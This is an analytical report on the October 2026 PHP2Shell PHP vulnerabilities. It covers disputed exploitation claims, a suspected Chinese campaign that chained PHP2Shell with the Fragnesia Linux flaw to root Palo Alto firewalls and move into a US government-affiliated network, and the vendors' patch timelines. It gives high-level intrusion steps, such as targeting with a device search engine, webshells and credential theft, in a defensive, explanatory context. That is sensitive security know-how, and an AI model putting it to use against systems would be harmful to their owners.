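Calderone added the condition "if that holds up". Trail of Bits kept its exploit private, so outsiders could not test it, and a security firm benefits from being known for doing what others cannot. But the claim is plausible, because Wiz had also adapted its exploits to several applications. The claim is better evidence that a skilled team can attack ordinary servers than that criminals were already doing so.

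Sanabria wrote that Calif and Trail of Bits had not released their exploits, but thought someone would eventually reproduce their work. Andrew Obadiaru, the chief information security officer at Cobalt, told Greig that defenders should treat the quiet period as "borrowed time". He expected them to have days rather than weeks once a working technique reached botnets. The warning was sensible, but it depended on such a technique spreading, and the successful attacks on decoys do not show a botnet using one.

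### The government intrusion that Unit 42 linked to PHP2Shell

On 23 October, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, published its *Threat Brief* (2026), which linked PHP2Shell to an intrusion at a European government agency it did not name. For about two days, the agency appeared to be a confirmed victim.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) preserves Unit 42's original claim that within two hours of getting in, the attackers had reached password hashes and the secrets behind multi-factor authentication. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker may be able to reverse. The authentication secrets can let an intruder generate the extra codes meant to protect an account after someone steals its password.

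The attackers also opened a route into the agency's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts and permissions. They then tried to gain the rights of a domain administrator, who can control most of the computers on the network. Unit 42 reported the attempt but did not say that it succeeded.

Unit 42 also suspected that an AI agent did some of the work. The commands came in batches, with labels that divided the results into sections a program could easily read. This suggests an agent, but an ordinary script can label its output the same way.

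On 25 October Unit 42 withdrew the link to PHP2Shell. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that researchers had seen an attack "executed in the context of a vulnerable PHP application" and inferred that the attackers had used the new flaws. The company could not confirm this.

Unit 42 retracted its claim about how the attack began, but not its account of the intrusion itself. PHP applications can have their own weaknesses, such as a faulty login check or an unsafe upload page, and attackers used these long before October 2026. So finding an intruder on a server with a vulnerable version of PHP does not show which weakness let the intruder in. Karimi's evidence was stronger because it connected the request to the shell.

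Unit 42 did not rule PHP2Shell out either, so the case may involve one of the two flaws, but it does not count as a confirmed compromise. The Hacker News put the retraction at the top of its article, but the page's description for search engines and social networks still said that attackers had exploited PHP2Shell at a European government entity.

Sophos, another large security company, had made a similar correction a few days earlier. Greig reported that Sophos withdrew a claim of successful exploitation and wrote on the evening of 22 October that it was seeing only a "small number of failed exploitation attempts". Both companies corrected themselves quickly, but a list of victims compiled from the first week's headlines would have included at least two entries that their sources no longer supported.

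### What government agencies said

Officials were more cautious than some security companies. On 21 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about the flaws and said it had not seen anyone exploit them. The next day Thomas Caspers said Germany's BSI had seen attacks but no successful use of the flaws. Matthijs van Amelsfort, head of the Dutch agency, said there was no indication of active misuse.

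These statements fit what is now public, since the first documented successful attack on a web server came on 24 October. John Hultquist of Google was more careful. He wrote on X that his team had not validated any exploitation but that it might already have begun "in a limited fashion".

CISA changed its position on Monday 26 October, when it added both flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The catalogue sets patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies, which had three days, until Thursday 29 October, to patch PHP2Shell.

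Constantin noted that the entries named no victims and did not describe the evidence behind the decision. Karimi's findings were public by then, and the security company Dream published its account of firewall break-ins the same day. CISA may have relied on either or both, or on information it did not publish. The listing therefore adds an official judgement that exploitation was real, but it does not identify a compromised web server.

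It is also unclear why CISA listed both flaws, since Karimi's evidence covered only 109618. CISA may have had separate evidence for 109619, or may have treated the two as a pair. The question made little practical difference to administrators, because the same PHP update addressed both.

### The report that no WordPress site had been compromised

WordPress was the obvious worry because so many sites use it and Wiz had already demonstrated an attack on it. Calderone warned that if someone used an exploit like the one Trail of Bits described against standard WordPress sites, the result would be "a much bigger mess".

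Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that attackers had gained root on Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress site by 30 October.

Nobody can inspect every WordPress site, so a finding of no compromises can show at most that observers found none on the sites they watch. The main observers are hosting companies and makers of security software, and each sees mostly its own customers' sites. Defiant, for example, had confirmed no compromises by 22 October, but it mostly sees sites that run Wordfence.

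Those customers are not typical of the sites most at risk. On the day of the release, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) told customers of WordPress.com, which hosts sites for their owners, that their sites were already protected and they did not need to do anything. Finding no break-ins among sites like these is little evidence about whether attackers have broken into an old site on a cheap server that nobody has updated for years. Such a site may have no security plug-in to raise an alarm and no administrator to notice one.

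Some intrusions would be hard to detect even on a monitored site. A WordPress plug-in runs inside PHP, so an attacker who controls PHP could in principle interfere with it. An attacker who only copied data from memory might leave no new file for a scanner to find.

Still, mass compromise of WordPress sites probably did not happen in October. In July, when attackers exploited the separate wp2shell flaws in WordPress, Wiz found webshells on vulnerable servers, so researchers can evidently detect attacks on WordPress when they are common enough. If PHP2Shell had given attackers control of thousands of WordPress sites, some of the hosting companies, plug-in makers and researchers looking for it would probably have found traces. Attacks on a handful of carefully chosen sites would have been much easier to miss.

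Through November and into December, there still appears to have been no publicly confirmed compromise of a WordPress site using PHP2Shell. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted, which would be a strange question if attackers had taken over WordPress sites in large numbers. This evidence is only indirect, and a site owner who never noticed an intrusion would not have reported it.

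Arghire's report also predates the November patches, which showed that the October fix was incomplete. The result from 30 October therefore doesn't show that a site that stopped updating after October was protected, and "none confirmed" is a safer description than "none compromised".

### Real attacks without mass exploitation

Jake Knott, watchTowr's head of threat intelligence, argued that people were asking the wrong question. SC Media UK quoted him as saying that the important question was whether "reliable, indiscriminate exploitation" was under way, and that the answer for now was a firm no. Sophos likewise wrote on 26 October that PHP2Shell had not become the mass exploitation event many had expected.

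The evidence on web servers supports Knott. Indiscriminate exploitation means that attackers can send the same exploit to servers they know nothing about and gain control of many of them. The six successful attacks that GreyNoise recorded are far too few to suggest that this was happening. If it had been, the decoys running vulnerable PHP should have been among the first machines compromised, and in much larger numbers.

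Reliability is harder to judge. Karimi's 35 shells suggest that the exploit could work repeatedly on one favourable set-up, and Trail of Bits claimed much greater reliability for its own. An exploit can also be reliable against one kind of target and useless against everything else. The firewall attackers, for example, used an exploit adapted to a particular product against selected devices. Knott's answer combined reliability with the range of targets, so it could be correct even while attackers were succeeding against targets they had studied.

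Hutchins said on 23 October that some companies reporting "exploitation" seemed to mean targeted attacks by skilled groups, probably working for states, while others were counting mass attempts with code that did not work. At the time, Hutchins had seen evidence only of the mass attempts. The firewall campaign, which became public three days later, fits the description of targeted attacks much better.

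Large monitoring networks are also most likely to miss careful attackers. The security company CYFIRMA reported a suspected North Korean operation that used 21 compromised machines to examine 216 selected PHP servers in Asia, Australia, the Middle East, Europe and the United States. The operators worked slowly and abandoned a machine at the first sign that someone was blocking it. CYFIRMA had moderate confidence that the person behind the operation was connected to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. It described the activity as scanning, so the case shows that the operators were interested in these servers but not that they broke into any.

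Calderone distinguished between a large number of attempts, an exploit that works on one particular server, and mass exploitation that works across many set-ups. By the end of October there was good evidence of the first two on web servers and none of the third. Calderone still thought administrators should install the update. Hutchins gave a practical reason to do so while attacks were still rare. Someone had built a scanner that could identify vulnerable servers remotely, so several groups probably already had target lists ready in case a reliable exploit became available.

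## The suspected Chinese campaign that took over 25 servers

On 26 October, the day after Unit 42 withdrew its claim about the European agency, the Israeli security company Dream reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell to break into organisations. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes attacks on firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Some belonged to what Dream called a US government-affiliated environment. Real organisations were using these firewalls, unlike Karimi's and GreyNoise's decoys, on which the exploit had also worked.

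Dream suspected a Chinese attacker who had some help from AI. It has good evidence for the break-ins, but weaker evidence about who was responsible and how much AI contributed.

### The records Dream recovered

Dream discovered the campaign on 25 October through threat hunting, searching for traces of attackers without waiting for an alarm. The company said it had used Hero, its autonomous research product. The researchers recovered the exploit, target lists, attack logs and about 40 scripts for use after a break-in. They also found AI tools installed in the attackers' infrastructure, so at least some of the material seems to have come from the attackers' machines rather than the victims'.

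Working files like these can reveal much more than a honeypot, which records only the requests that reach it. They can include targets the attacker considered and dropped, and victims who haven't noticed the intrusion. But they are a poor guide to what happened next on a victim's network, such as whether an administrator found the intruder and shut off access.

Kfir Fleischer, Dream's vice-president of cyber research, told Greig that the logs recorded successful exploitation. After installing a webshell on a firewall, the attackers used it to check that they had root access, and the logs include its reply. Like Karimi's evidence, this reply links an attack to its effect on the target. A faulty script can report a success that never happened, as Taylor found with many of the public exploits, but a reply from the webshell itself is harder to explain as a script error.

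Outsiders can check little of Dream's account, which does not name the victims, the affected software versions or the firewall's maker, though Dream said it had notified the maker. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*, identified the products as Palo Alto Networks firewalls four days after Dream published its report.

Fleischer said Dream was working with the manufacturer and the relevant authorities. When Greig asked CISA about the report, it declined to comment and referred him to its earlier advisories on PHP2Shell. The many news stories about the US victim therefore all rely on Dream's account.

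### How the attackers chose their targets

The attackers began by using FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, to find about 19,000 firewalls around the world whose management interfaces anyone could reach. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), they then ran their own scanner to learn which firewalls were online and what software they ran, and about 5,000 returned a version number. The attackers kept only the 240 that were in the four countries and ran suitable releases, just over 1% of the original list.

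Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two to three days after PHP published its fixes. Dream said the exploit was not a copy of any public one. The attackers had apparently developed it independently and adapted it to this firewall, the kind of tailoring experts had expected.

It is unclear how many of the 240 firewalls the attackers tried to exploit. Fleischer described "running mass exploitation on all targets" that met the criteria, and The Hacker News also described an automated tool working from the target list. But WinFuture's *China-Hacker nutzen PHP2Shell, um Firewalls auszuschalten* (2026), a German summary of Dream's findings, reported that the attackers attacked 25 firewalls and installed webshells on 24.

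The exploit worked about one time in ten if the attackers tried all 240 targets, but almost never failed if they tried only 25. Fleischer's description makes it somewhat more likely that they tried all 240, since he had the logs, but his phrase could also mean the targets they planned to attack, not those they tried.

The success rate of about one in ten was still higher than any that had been documented against ordinary web servers. The narrow choice of targets also helps explain why the large monitoring networks recorded so few successes that week, since a decoy that looked like an ordinary website would not have been on the list of 240 targets.

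### Why some accounts have 24 devices and others 25

Press accounts disagree about the size of the campaign because Dream's headline figure differs from the one its researchers gave in more detail.

| Source | Devices | US government-affiliated systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dream, opening summary | 25 servers with root access | 3 servers |
| The Hacker News | 25 servers with root access | 3 systems |
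| Fleischer, speaking to Greig | 24 firewalls | 2 firewalls |
| WinFuture | 25 firewalls attacked, 24 given webshells | 2 servers, then an internal management server |

*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) also reports 24 compromised firewalls. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reports two servers at the US organisation.

The third US system was probably the management server, which WinFuture reported the attackers entered from one of the two firewalls. If so, Dream's count of "three specific servers" and Fleischer's count of two firewalls would both be correct, because Fleischer's count covers only the firewalls.

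The same server might explain the other gap, since 24 firewalls and one management server make 25, but WinFuture reports that the attackers targeted 25 firewalls. They may instead have gained root on the last firewall but failed to leave a webshell there, or the attack on it may have failed and Dream's headline is too high by one. The safest figure is 24 compromised firewalls, because Fleischer and WinFuture both report that the attackers left 22 alone after installing a webshell and pursued two further.

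### From the firewalls into a US network

PHP2Shell gave the attackers only limited access to each firewall, so they used Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), to gain root access, which gives full control of the device. Marcus Hutchins told Greig that this second step was unsurprising, and that full control lets an attacker do "just about anything the device is capable of doing".

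On the 22 firewalls, the attackers installed webshells and did nothing further. They may have planned to come back, or they may have had no interest in the owners. Dream found the records only a day or two after the attacks, so the lack of further activity is weak evidence of what the attackers intended.

The attackers focused much more on the two US firewalls. The first crashed soon after they took it over. They spent two hours checking whether it had come back, and when it had not, they attacked the second one the next day. They used that firewall to reach the internal server where the organisation managed its firewalls. WinFuture reported that this gave them the settings and login details of every firewall the organisation managed there.

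The attackers moved from that server to the organisation's Active Directory. They recovered the password of a service account, which is an account meant for software rather than a person, and listed the domain's users and groups. Even without more passwords, an intruder can use such a list to see who works there and which accounts are worth attacking. Greig reported that the attackers also obtained private keys and a map of the network.

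The attackers also tried to guess other users' passwords and to create extra accounts that would let them back in. Dream was less sure whether these attempts succeeded. "If any of these attacks worked", it wrote, the damage went well beyond the firewalls. The records do confirm that the attackers stole credentials and listed the directory.

Dream could not determine the full extent of the compromise but thought the attackers probably still had access to the internal network. It was reasonable for the organisation to assume this, because installing an update would not have cancelled stolen passwords or keys, and closing the management page to the internet would not necessarily have removed an intruder who was already inside.

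The title of Dream's report refers to "US Government Servers", but the text mostly describes the victim as "government-affiliated", and Greig noted that Dream did not specify the affiliation. The victim might be an agency, a contractor or a publicly funded body, so Coker's headline about a "US Government Network" is more definite than the evidence allows.

Dream also saw a "clear-cut focus" on government targets, but Fleischer's own account seems to support a more limited claim. The attackers selected firewalls by country and software version, broke into two dozen, and found that two had links to government. Their later actions make their interest in government clear, but nothing in how they selected the firewalls shows that they set out to attack this organisation.

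### Fragnesia and the 31 October deadline

Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) had been public since May 2026. Its CVSS score is 7.8, lower than the scores of the two PHP flaws, because an attacker cannot exploit it remotely. FORSMILE's *【緊急】Linuxカーネル「Fragnesia」CVE-2026-46300* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, explained that Red Hat, a major supplier of Linux, rated it "Important" because the attacker first needs an account on the machine. PHP2Shell gave attackers access equivalent to having an account.

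The finder of Fragnesia had published a proof of concept in May, so the attackers did not need to discover a second flaw. By late October, Red Hat and Ubuntu had released patched kernels, but firewall owners normally cannot replace the kernel themselves and must wait for the manufacturer, as with PHP. Fragnesia looked less urgent in May, when an attacker still needed a way onto the device, but it became much more serious once PHP2Shell provided one.

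CISA added Fragnesia to the KEV catalogue on 28 October and gave federal civilian agencies until 31 October to deal with it. Zorz (2026), in *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day*, reported that agencies also had to carry out forensic triage, which means checking for signs of an earlier intrusion. CISA evidently considered Fragnesia more urgent than a vulnerability in VMware's server software that it listed the same day, which had a deadline of 11 November.

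CISA wrote that attackers could combine Fragnesia with the two PHP flaws "to implant PHP webshells and run commands as root". This closely matches what Dream described two days earlier. But FORSMILE pointed out that CISA gave no date, attacker or number of attacks in the entry, and did not say that anyone had used the combination in a real attack. The listing means CISA judged that someone had exploited Fragnesia. This supports Dream's account but doesn't confirm it, because CISA could have had a different incident in mind.

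Dream gave both PHP2Shell CVE numbers for the firewall exploit, which may explain why CISA had listed both PHP flaws on 26 October.

### The attribution to China

Dream described the operation as "what appeared to be" a Chinese campaign and did not link it to any known group. Fleischer told Greig that the attribution was based on the attackers' use of the Chinese language, known Chinese tools and Chinese AI models. According to WinFuture, Dream also thought the operation might be state-backed, because all four countries it hit are important targets for Chinese intelligence.

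The language is probably the best of these clues, although many Chinese speakers have no connection with the Chinese state, and a careful attacker can plant misleading text. The tools are weaker evidence, because people outside China can also use FOFA, DeepSeek and Kimi. The attackers had also installed Claude Code, a coding tool from the American company Anthropic, so the origin of their tools is a poor guide to their nationality.

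The choice of countries is stronger evidence of motive. A criminal seeking money would have had little reason to discard most of the world's exposed firewalls and keep those in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the United States. North Korea also spies on several of these countries, but the inclusion of Taiwan makes China a better fit. The interest in a government-affiliated network and its user directory is also consistent with espionage. This evidence doesn't identify an agency or rule out a contractor or a freelance group hoping to sell the access.

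Hutchins went a little further than Dream and said the report appeared to concern a Chinese actor known for attacking edge devices, such as the firewalls and routers at the boundary of a network. His opinion is more credible because he had been following PHP2Shell attacks closely and had warned against exaggerated claims. But he was commenting on Dream's findings, and Greig's article includes no separate evidence from him.

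None of the four governments appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution, and China does not appear to have publicly denied it. CISA's refusal to comment is not evidence either way. Some of the coverage was more certain than Dream. Fadilpašić (2026) dropped "suspected" from the headline, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, while The Hacker News kept it.

A separate case in Israel shows why tools can be misleading. IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) summarised an investigation by Check Point, an Israeli security company, into break-ins through its network gateways. The first wave began on 30 October, about a week after a fix became available, and the method of entry was consistent with PHP2Shell. The attackers then installed a backdoor, destroyed data and left a political message.

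Some malware used by the attackers who destroyed data at Israeli organisations overlapped with tools that researchers had previously tied to a China-linked espionage group. The overlap does not prove that the group was responsible, because attackers can share, buy or steal one another's tools. Destroying data also did not fit the group's usual motive, and IntelFusions treated the origin of the attack as unresolved. In Dream's case, both the tools and the targets suggest a Chinese origin, which is the most likely explanation but remains unconfirmed.

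### How much the attackers used AI

Dream found Claude Code installed in the attack infrastructure. It also found aiscan, an AI-powered platform for finding and attacking weaknesses, which the attackers had set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi. The attackers therefore had AI tools ready to use, but these findings don't show which tasks, if any, they gave the tools. Dream listed access keys for FOFA under the same heading, but FOFA is a search engine, and using it is not evidence of AI assistance.

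Dream's researchers suspected that a language model had helped write the scripts because of the code's structure, the style of the comments and the consistency across about 40 scripts. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that AI had written either the scripts or the exploit. A single careful programmer working from a template could produce similar files. Unit 42 had relied on a similar clue, neatly labelled output, when it suspected an AI agent in the European intrusion.

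Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network equipment company Cisco, had firmer evidence of AI use in another campaign, by a group it calls UAT-10147. Its researchers saw the group use AI-generated operating instructions, attack scripts and troubleshooting steps in real intrusions. Talos described the group as Chinese-speaking, which is more cautious than "Chinese" because it leaves open whom the members work for.

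Some AI help in the firewall campaign is still quite likely. By October 2026, programmers routinely used AI coding tools, and it would be odd for an attacker to install two and use neither. Fitting a PHP2Shell exploit to a firewall is also similar to work Wiz had used frontier models for. Dream sells AI security products and has an interest in drawing attention to AI-assisted attacks, but it wrote that the operation did not appear to be fully autonomous. The attackers' decision to concentrate on one organisation also looks like a human choice.

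The attackers were using a tailored exploit two days after the fixes came out. That speed could be further evidence of AI, but Dream's timeline of the operation begins with "setup" on 8 October, almost two weeks before the release. If the setup included work on the PHP flaws, the attackers knew about them before the leak and had much longer than two days. That would be more troubling than any use of AI, because the flaws were still supposed to be secret.

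The date does not prove this, because an attacker might spend the first days of an operation renting servers or preparing the part that used Fragnesia, which was already public. Amazon's decoys recorded the unexplained PHP2Shell attempt on 17 October, nine days after the setup began, but no published evidence connects it to this campaign.

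## Palo Alto Networks firewalls: what the company confirmed and fixed

Dream wrote that the firewalls came from a "large vendor", which it did not name for security reasons. On 28 October, two days after Dream's report, Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell against its products. The next day, its researchers confirmed the method Dream had described. The company had known since at least 21 October that every version of its firewall software had the flaws, but it was still preparing fixes when most of the attacks happened.

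### Why a firewall runs PHP

A firewall controls which traffic passes between an organisation's network and the internet. Administrators set its rules through web pages, so the firewall contains a small web server, and Palo Alto Networks used PHP for those pages. The problem is that this makes the firewall itself a web application (The Hacker News, *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall*, 2026).

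The PAN-OS management interface consists of web pages for people and an XML API that gives other programs access to the firewall's settings. PHP2Shell affected only these two services, according to the company's advisory as reported in The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). Traffic such as an employee's email passes through the firewall without reaching the PHP code, so an attacker could not exploit the flaws just by sending data through the device. The attacker had to be able to connect to the management interface, but did not need a password.

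Most of these firewalls have a separate network port for management. The ports that carry ordinary network traffic belong to what the company calls the dataplane. An administrator can also open the management pages on a dataplane port by attaching a "management profile" to it, and according to the advisory, that port was then vulnerable too. An owner who checked only the dedicated port could have missed an exposed page on another port.

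### How many management interfaces were exposed

Palo Alto Networks has long told customers to let only trusted internal addresses reach the management interface. Internet access to it is off by default, according to *Купили защиту от хакеров, получили точку входа* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab. The owner of an exposed firewall had therefore probably turned that access on, perhaps to manage a branch office remotely.

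Many owners had already heard this advice in 2024, when the company dealt with CVE-2024-0012, a flaw that let anyone who could reach the same interface skip the login and become an administrator. Unit 42 wrote that restricting access to the interface greatly reduced the risk, and that it was working with customers on the "very small number" of devices with exposed interfaces. Antipov writes that in February 2025 researchers found another combination of flaws that gave attackers root access on PAN-OS firewalls.

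The best public figure for October 2026 comes from the attackers, who counted about 19,000 exposed firewalls using the search engine FOFA. Neither Palo Alto Networks nor any independent scanning group appears to have published a count. The attackers' figure may be too high, since such search engines keep old results and cannot always recognise decoys, and the attackers' scanner got a version number from only about 5,000 of the firewalls. Even so, the attackers could probably reach thousands of firewalls, which can still be a "very small number" as a share of all the firewalls the company has sold.

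### What an intruder gains from a firewall

Antipov wrote that root access to a firewall lets an attacker change the security rules, read confidential settings and move further into the network. For example, an intruder could add a rule that admits their own traffic.

A firewall has to be connected to the network it protects, and it often stores login details for other systems. The attackers in the US case used that connection to move from a firewall into the internal network. A break-in at a website can also be very serious, especially if the site holds customers' data, but many organisations keep their public website apart from their internal systems or pay another company to host it. Panorama, which the company's advisory also covered, is an even more valuable target than a single firewall because it controls many firewalls at once.

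Suppliers and engineers often connect to factory and power plant systems from outside through these firewalls, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Attackers chain two flaws against exposed Palo Alto firewall management interfaces* (2026). An intruder who controls the firewall may be able to reach those systems the same way.

Attackers also target firewalls from other companies, including Fortinet, a competitor that makes the FortiGate range. A week before the PHP2Shell release, *Unit 42 Uncovers PEERSTITCH, a Stealthy FortiGate Implant* (Gott and Westfall, 2026) described an intrusion in which attackers used a flaw from 2024 to target more than 500 firewalls. The malware stayed in the device's memory, where a search of its stored files would not find it.

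### The first advisory on 21 October

Palo Alto Networks published *Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) at 16:00 UTC on 21 October, a little over two hours after PHP released its fixes. It listed all versions of PAN-OS and Panorama as affected and gave the fix date as "TBD" (to be determined). Firewalls were vulnerable without any special configuration. Several of the company's other products were not affected, including its cloud services Prisma Access and Cloud NGFW.

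Palo Alto Networks said it knew of no malicious exploitation of its products. That was probably true of what it knew, since most of the attacks Dream found came on 23 and 24 October.

The company's severity rating is harder to defend. The company gave the flaws 8.7 out of 10, below PHP's 9.2, and suggested "moderate" urgency. CVSS scores combine separate ratings for whether an attacker can read data, change data or put the product out of action. The company entered "none" for the first two and "high" for the third, so its score was for an attacker who could knock a firewall offline but could not read or alter anything on it.

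The same page described both flaws as allowing remote code execution, which normally lets an attacker do all three. The company may have scored only what its engineers had reproduced by that afternoon. But an administrator with many urgent repairs could reasonably have put a "moderate" one near the bottom of the list, and within three days attackers had full control of two dozen firewalls.

The advisory said the risk was highest when the management interface accepted connections from the internet. The score fell to 7.1 if the interface accepted connections only from a jump box, a single, closely guarded computer that administrators must log in to before reaching sensitive equipment.

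### Fixes in stages until 30 October

Firewall owners had to wait for Palo Alto Networks to add PHP's fix to PAN-OS. Zorz (2026) reported in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* that the company had not released any fixed version as of 22 October.

Customers run different lines of PAN-OS, such as 10.2 and 11.2, and each line has several maintenance releases. The company prepared a separate fix, called a hotfix, for each of 20 releases. By 26 October it had published hotfixes for only some releases in the 10.2, 11.1 and 11.2 lines and promised the rest by 30 October, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026), a Japanese news report. The table combines that report with the list The Hacker News published on 29 October.

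| PAN-OS line | Any fix by 26 October? | Hotfixes available in the 29 October list | Hotfixes still due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.2 | No | 1 of 1 | None |
| 12.1 | No | 1 of 3 | One on 29 October, one on 30 October |
| 11.2 | Yes | 4 of 5 | One on 30 October |
| 11.1 | Yes | 5 of 6 | One on 30 October |
| 10.2 | Yes | 3 of 5 | One on 29 October, one on 30 October |

Customers on the 12.1 line waited longest. They had no fix on 26 October and only one of three by the 29th. The two newest lines were the last to get any fix, possibly because the company started with the versions most of its customers ran.

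Four of the 20 hotfixes were due on 30 October, nine days after PHP's release. CISA had told federal civilian agencies to deal with PHP2Shell by 29 October, so an agency running one of those four releases could not meet the deadline by installing that release's hotfix. It could have moved to another release in the same line that already had a fix, but administrators are usually wary of rushing such a bigger change because a failed firewall can cut off a whole organisation.

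On 22 October even the newest PAN-OS release had both flaws, and the company was still working through its list when the attacks began the next day. These dates also cast doubt on Fadilpašić's report that firewalls "running outdated OS" seemed to be the target, although the attackers did choose particular versions, and some of those may have been old. Many of the victims could have prevented the break-in by closing the management interface to the internet, but probably not by keeping their software up to date.

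### What customers could do while they waited

From the start, the company mainly advised customers to restrict access to the management interface. This cost nothing and worked on every version, but administrators who relied on remote access would first have needed another way to connect, such as a jump box.

The company also offered filtering: its firewalls can block traffic that matches signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Customers who used the Frontier Virtual Patching service on PAN-OS 12.2.4 received a PHP2Shell signature at 05:21 UTC on 21 October, more than eight hours before PHP's release. The company scheduled its standard signatures for later that day, once the flaws were public.

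These signatures were most useful for protecting web servers behind a firewall. They gave the firewall itself less protection, because traffic to its dedicated management port does not normally pass through the part of the device that inspects traffic. This is presumably why the company told customers without a fix to send management traffic through a dataplane port, where the firewall could inspect it.

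Administrators needed to follow that advice with care, because it involved attaching a management profile to a dataplane port, which makes such a port vulnerable. The advice was reasonable if the administrator also limited who could connect. If the port faced the internet and accepted connections from anyone, the firewall's safety would have depended on the signatures recognising every version of the attack.

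### From an inference to a confirmation

On Wednesday 28 October, the company updated its advisory to say that "active exploitation has been observed" against management interfaces exposed to the internet. The update did not name Dream or give the number of customers the attackers had reached.

The Hacker News suggested the next day that Palo Alto Networks might be Dream's unnamed vendor, writing that the events "may be related". It pointed out that Palo Alto Networks' warning came only days after Dream's report, and that other network security companies had not reported malicious exploitation of their products, linking to advisories from Cisco and Fortinet.

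The timing was good evidence, because Dream had already notified the manufacturer, and a company would be expected to check its products and warn its customers after such a notice. The silence of Cisco and Fortinet was weaker evidence, since a manufacturer may not know about an attack or may still be investigating it. The comparison also left out other firewall makers, such as Check Point, which later investigated break-ins through its own gateways that were consistent with PHP2Shell.

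According to Antipov, Unit 42 confirmed on 29 October that the attackers had combined PHP2Shell and Fragnesia, after independently examining their tools. The next day Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reported that Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks by a suspected state-linked group on a small number of customers' firewalls. Jones credited both Dream and Unit 42 for the account of the campaign.

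Palo Alto Networks' confirmation of the attacks is much stronger evidence than the inference from timing. It also strengthens Dream's report, which outsiders had been unable to check. The confirmation is credible because the company had a commercial reason to play down attacks on its own products. Unit 42 also had reason to be careful, because it had withdrawn its claim about a European agency four days earlier.

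SecurityWeek's reports by Arghire changed in the same way. The headline and summary on 28 October mentioned "firewalls" without naming a manufacturer, and those on 30 October said that attackers had "rooted" Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The later statement is most likely based on Dream's records and Unit 42's confirmation, which came between the two reports, and does not appear to describe a separate group of victims.

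Accounts differ on whether the attackers took over 24 devices or 25. Jones's article describes the 25 systems as PAN-OS firewalls and management servers, which supports the explanation that the 25th was a management server.

### The company's estimate of the damage

Palo Alto Networks has not published the number of victims, but Antipov reported the company's estimate that the attacks affected about 0.02% of its devices in use worldwide, or one in 5,000. The company said it had contacted the affected customers directly.

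The estimate must refer to a much smaller group than all firewalls with an exposed management interface, most likely those on which the company saw signs of an attack. If the 19,000 exposed firewalls that the attackers found were 0.02% of the total, the company would have about 95 million devices in use, which is far too many to believe.

If that group were just Dream's 25 systems, the company would have about 125,000 devices in use. At the same percentage, 500,000 devices would mean about 100 victims. The company did not publish the total alongside the percentage, so the estimate fits Dream's count but could also fit a campaign several times larger.

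The company's estimate is better treated as a minimum. A manufacturer can see signs of trouble in the diagnostic data that firewalls send it, or when a customer asks for help. It would be less likely to hear about a firewall whose owner had noticed nothing and shared no data.

### What Cisco and Fortinet said

Fortinet was better off than Palo Alto Networks because PHP2Shell did not affect FortiOS, its firewall operating system. Zorz reported that by 22 October Fortinet had cleared FortiOS and 11 other products. It was still checking another 12, including its FortiSIEM monitoring system and the server that manages its FortiClient software, and had no fixed versions or workarounds for them.

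Cisco was still investigating 31 products and cloud services and said there were no workarounds. Neither company had confirmed a vulnerable product by that date or reported an attack on its products by 29 October.

These answers were early and incomplete. Palo Alto Networks customers knew to restrict access immediately, but customers with one of the 43 products under review did not yet know whether they were affected. Fortinet's result means only that FortiOS did not have these two flaws. The PEERSTITCH intrusion shows that attackers had found other ways to target FortiGate devices.

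### The November warning and the Fragnesia fixes

Palo Alto Networks' October hotfixes removed the PHP flaws that the attackers had used to get in, but left Fragnesia, the Linux flaw that had given them root access. The company released fixes for Fragnesia on 24 November and announced them in its *PAN-SA-2026-0015 Security Bulletin* (2026).

By then Fragnesia had been public for about six months. CISA's deadline for federal agencies to deal with it had passed on 31 October, 24 days before the company had a fix. The October hotfixes reduced the danger of this delay because they blocked attackers from exploiting PHP2Shell through an exposed management interface, and the company knew of no way to use Fragnesia without doing that first.

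The bulletin gave different advice depending on how a customer had set up the firewall:

| Situation | The company's advice |
| --- | --- |
| The firewall already has an October PHP2Shell fix | It is protected against the known attack |
| Only trusted internal addresses can reach the management interface | The risk is much lower; upgrade at the next planned maintenance |
| The internet can reach the management interface, including through a dataplane port | Upgrade immediately and restrict access |

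On all 20 releases, the Fragnesia fix came in a later hotfix than the PHP2Shell fix. On PAN-OS 12.2.4, for example, the October fix for PHP2Shell was hotfix 1 and the November fix for Fragnesia was hotfix 3. A customer who updated in October therefore still had the Linux flaw. The second fix is still worth installing after the first, because the next attacker may find a different way in and would again need a way to gain root access.

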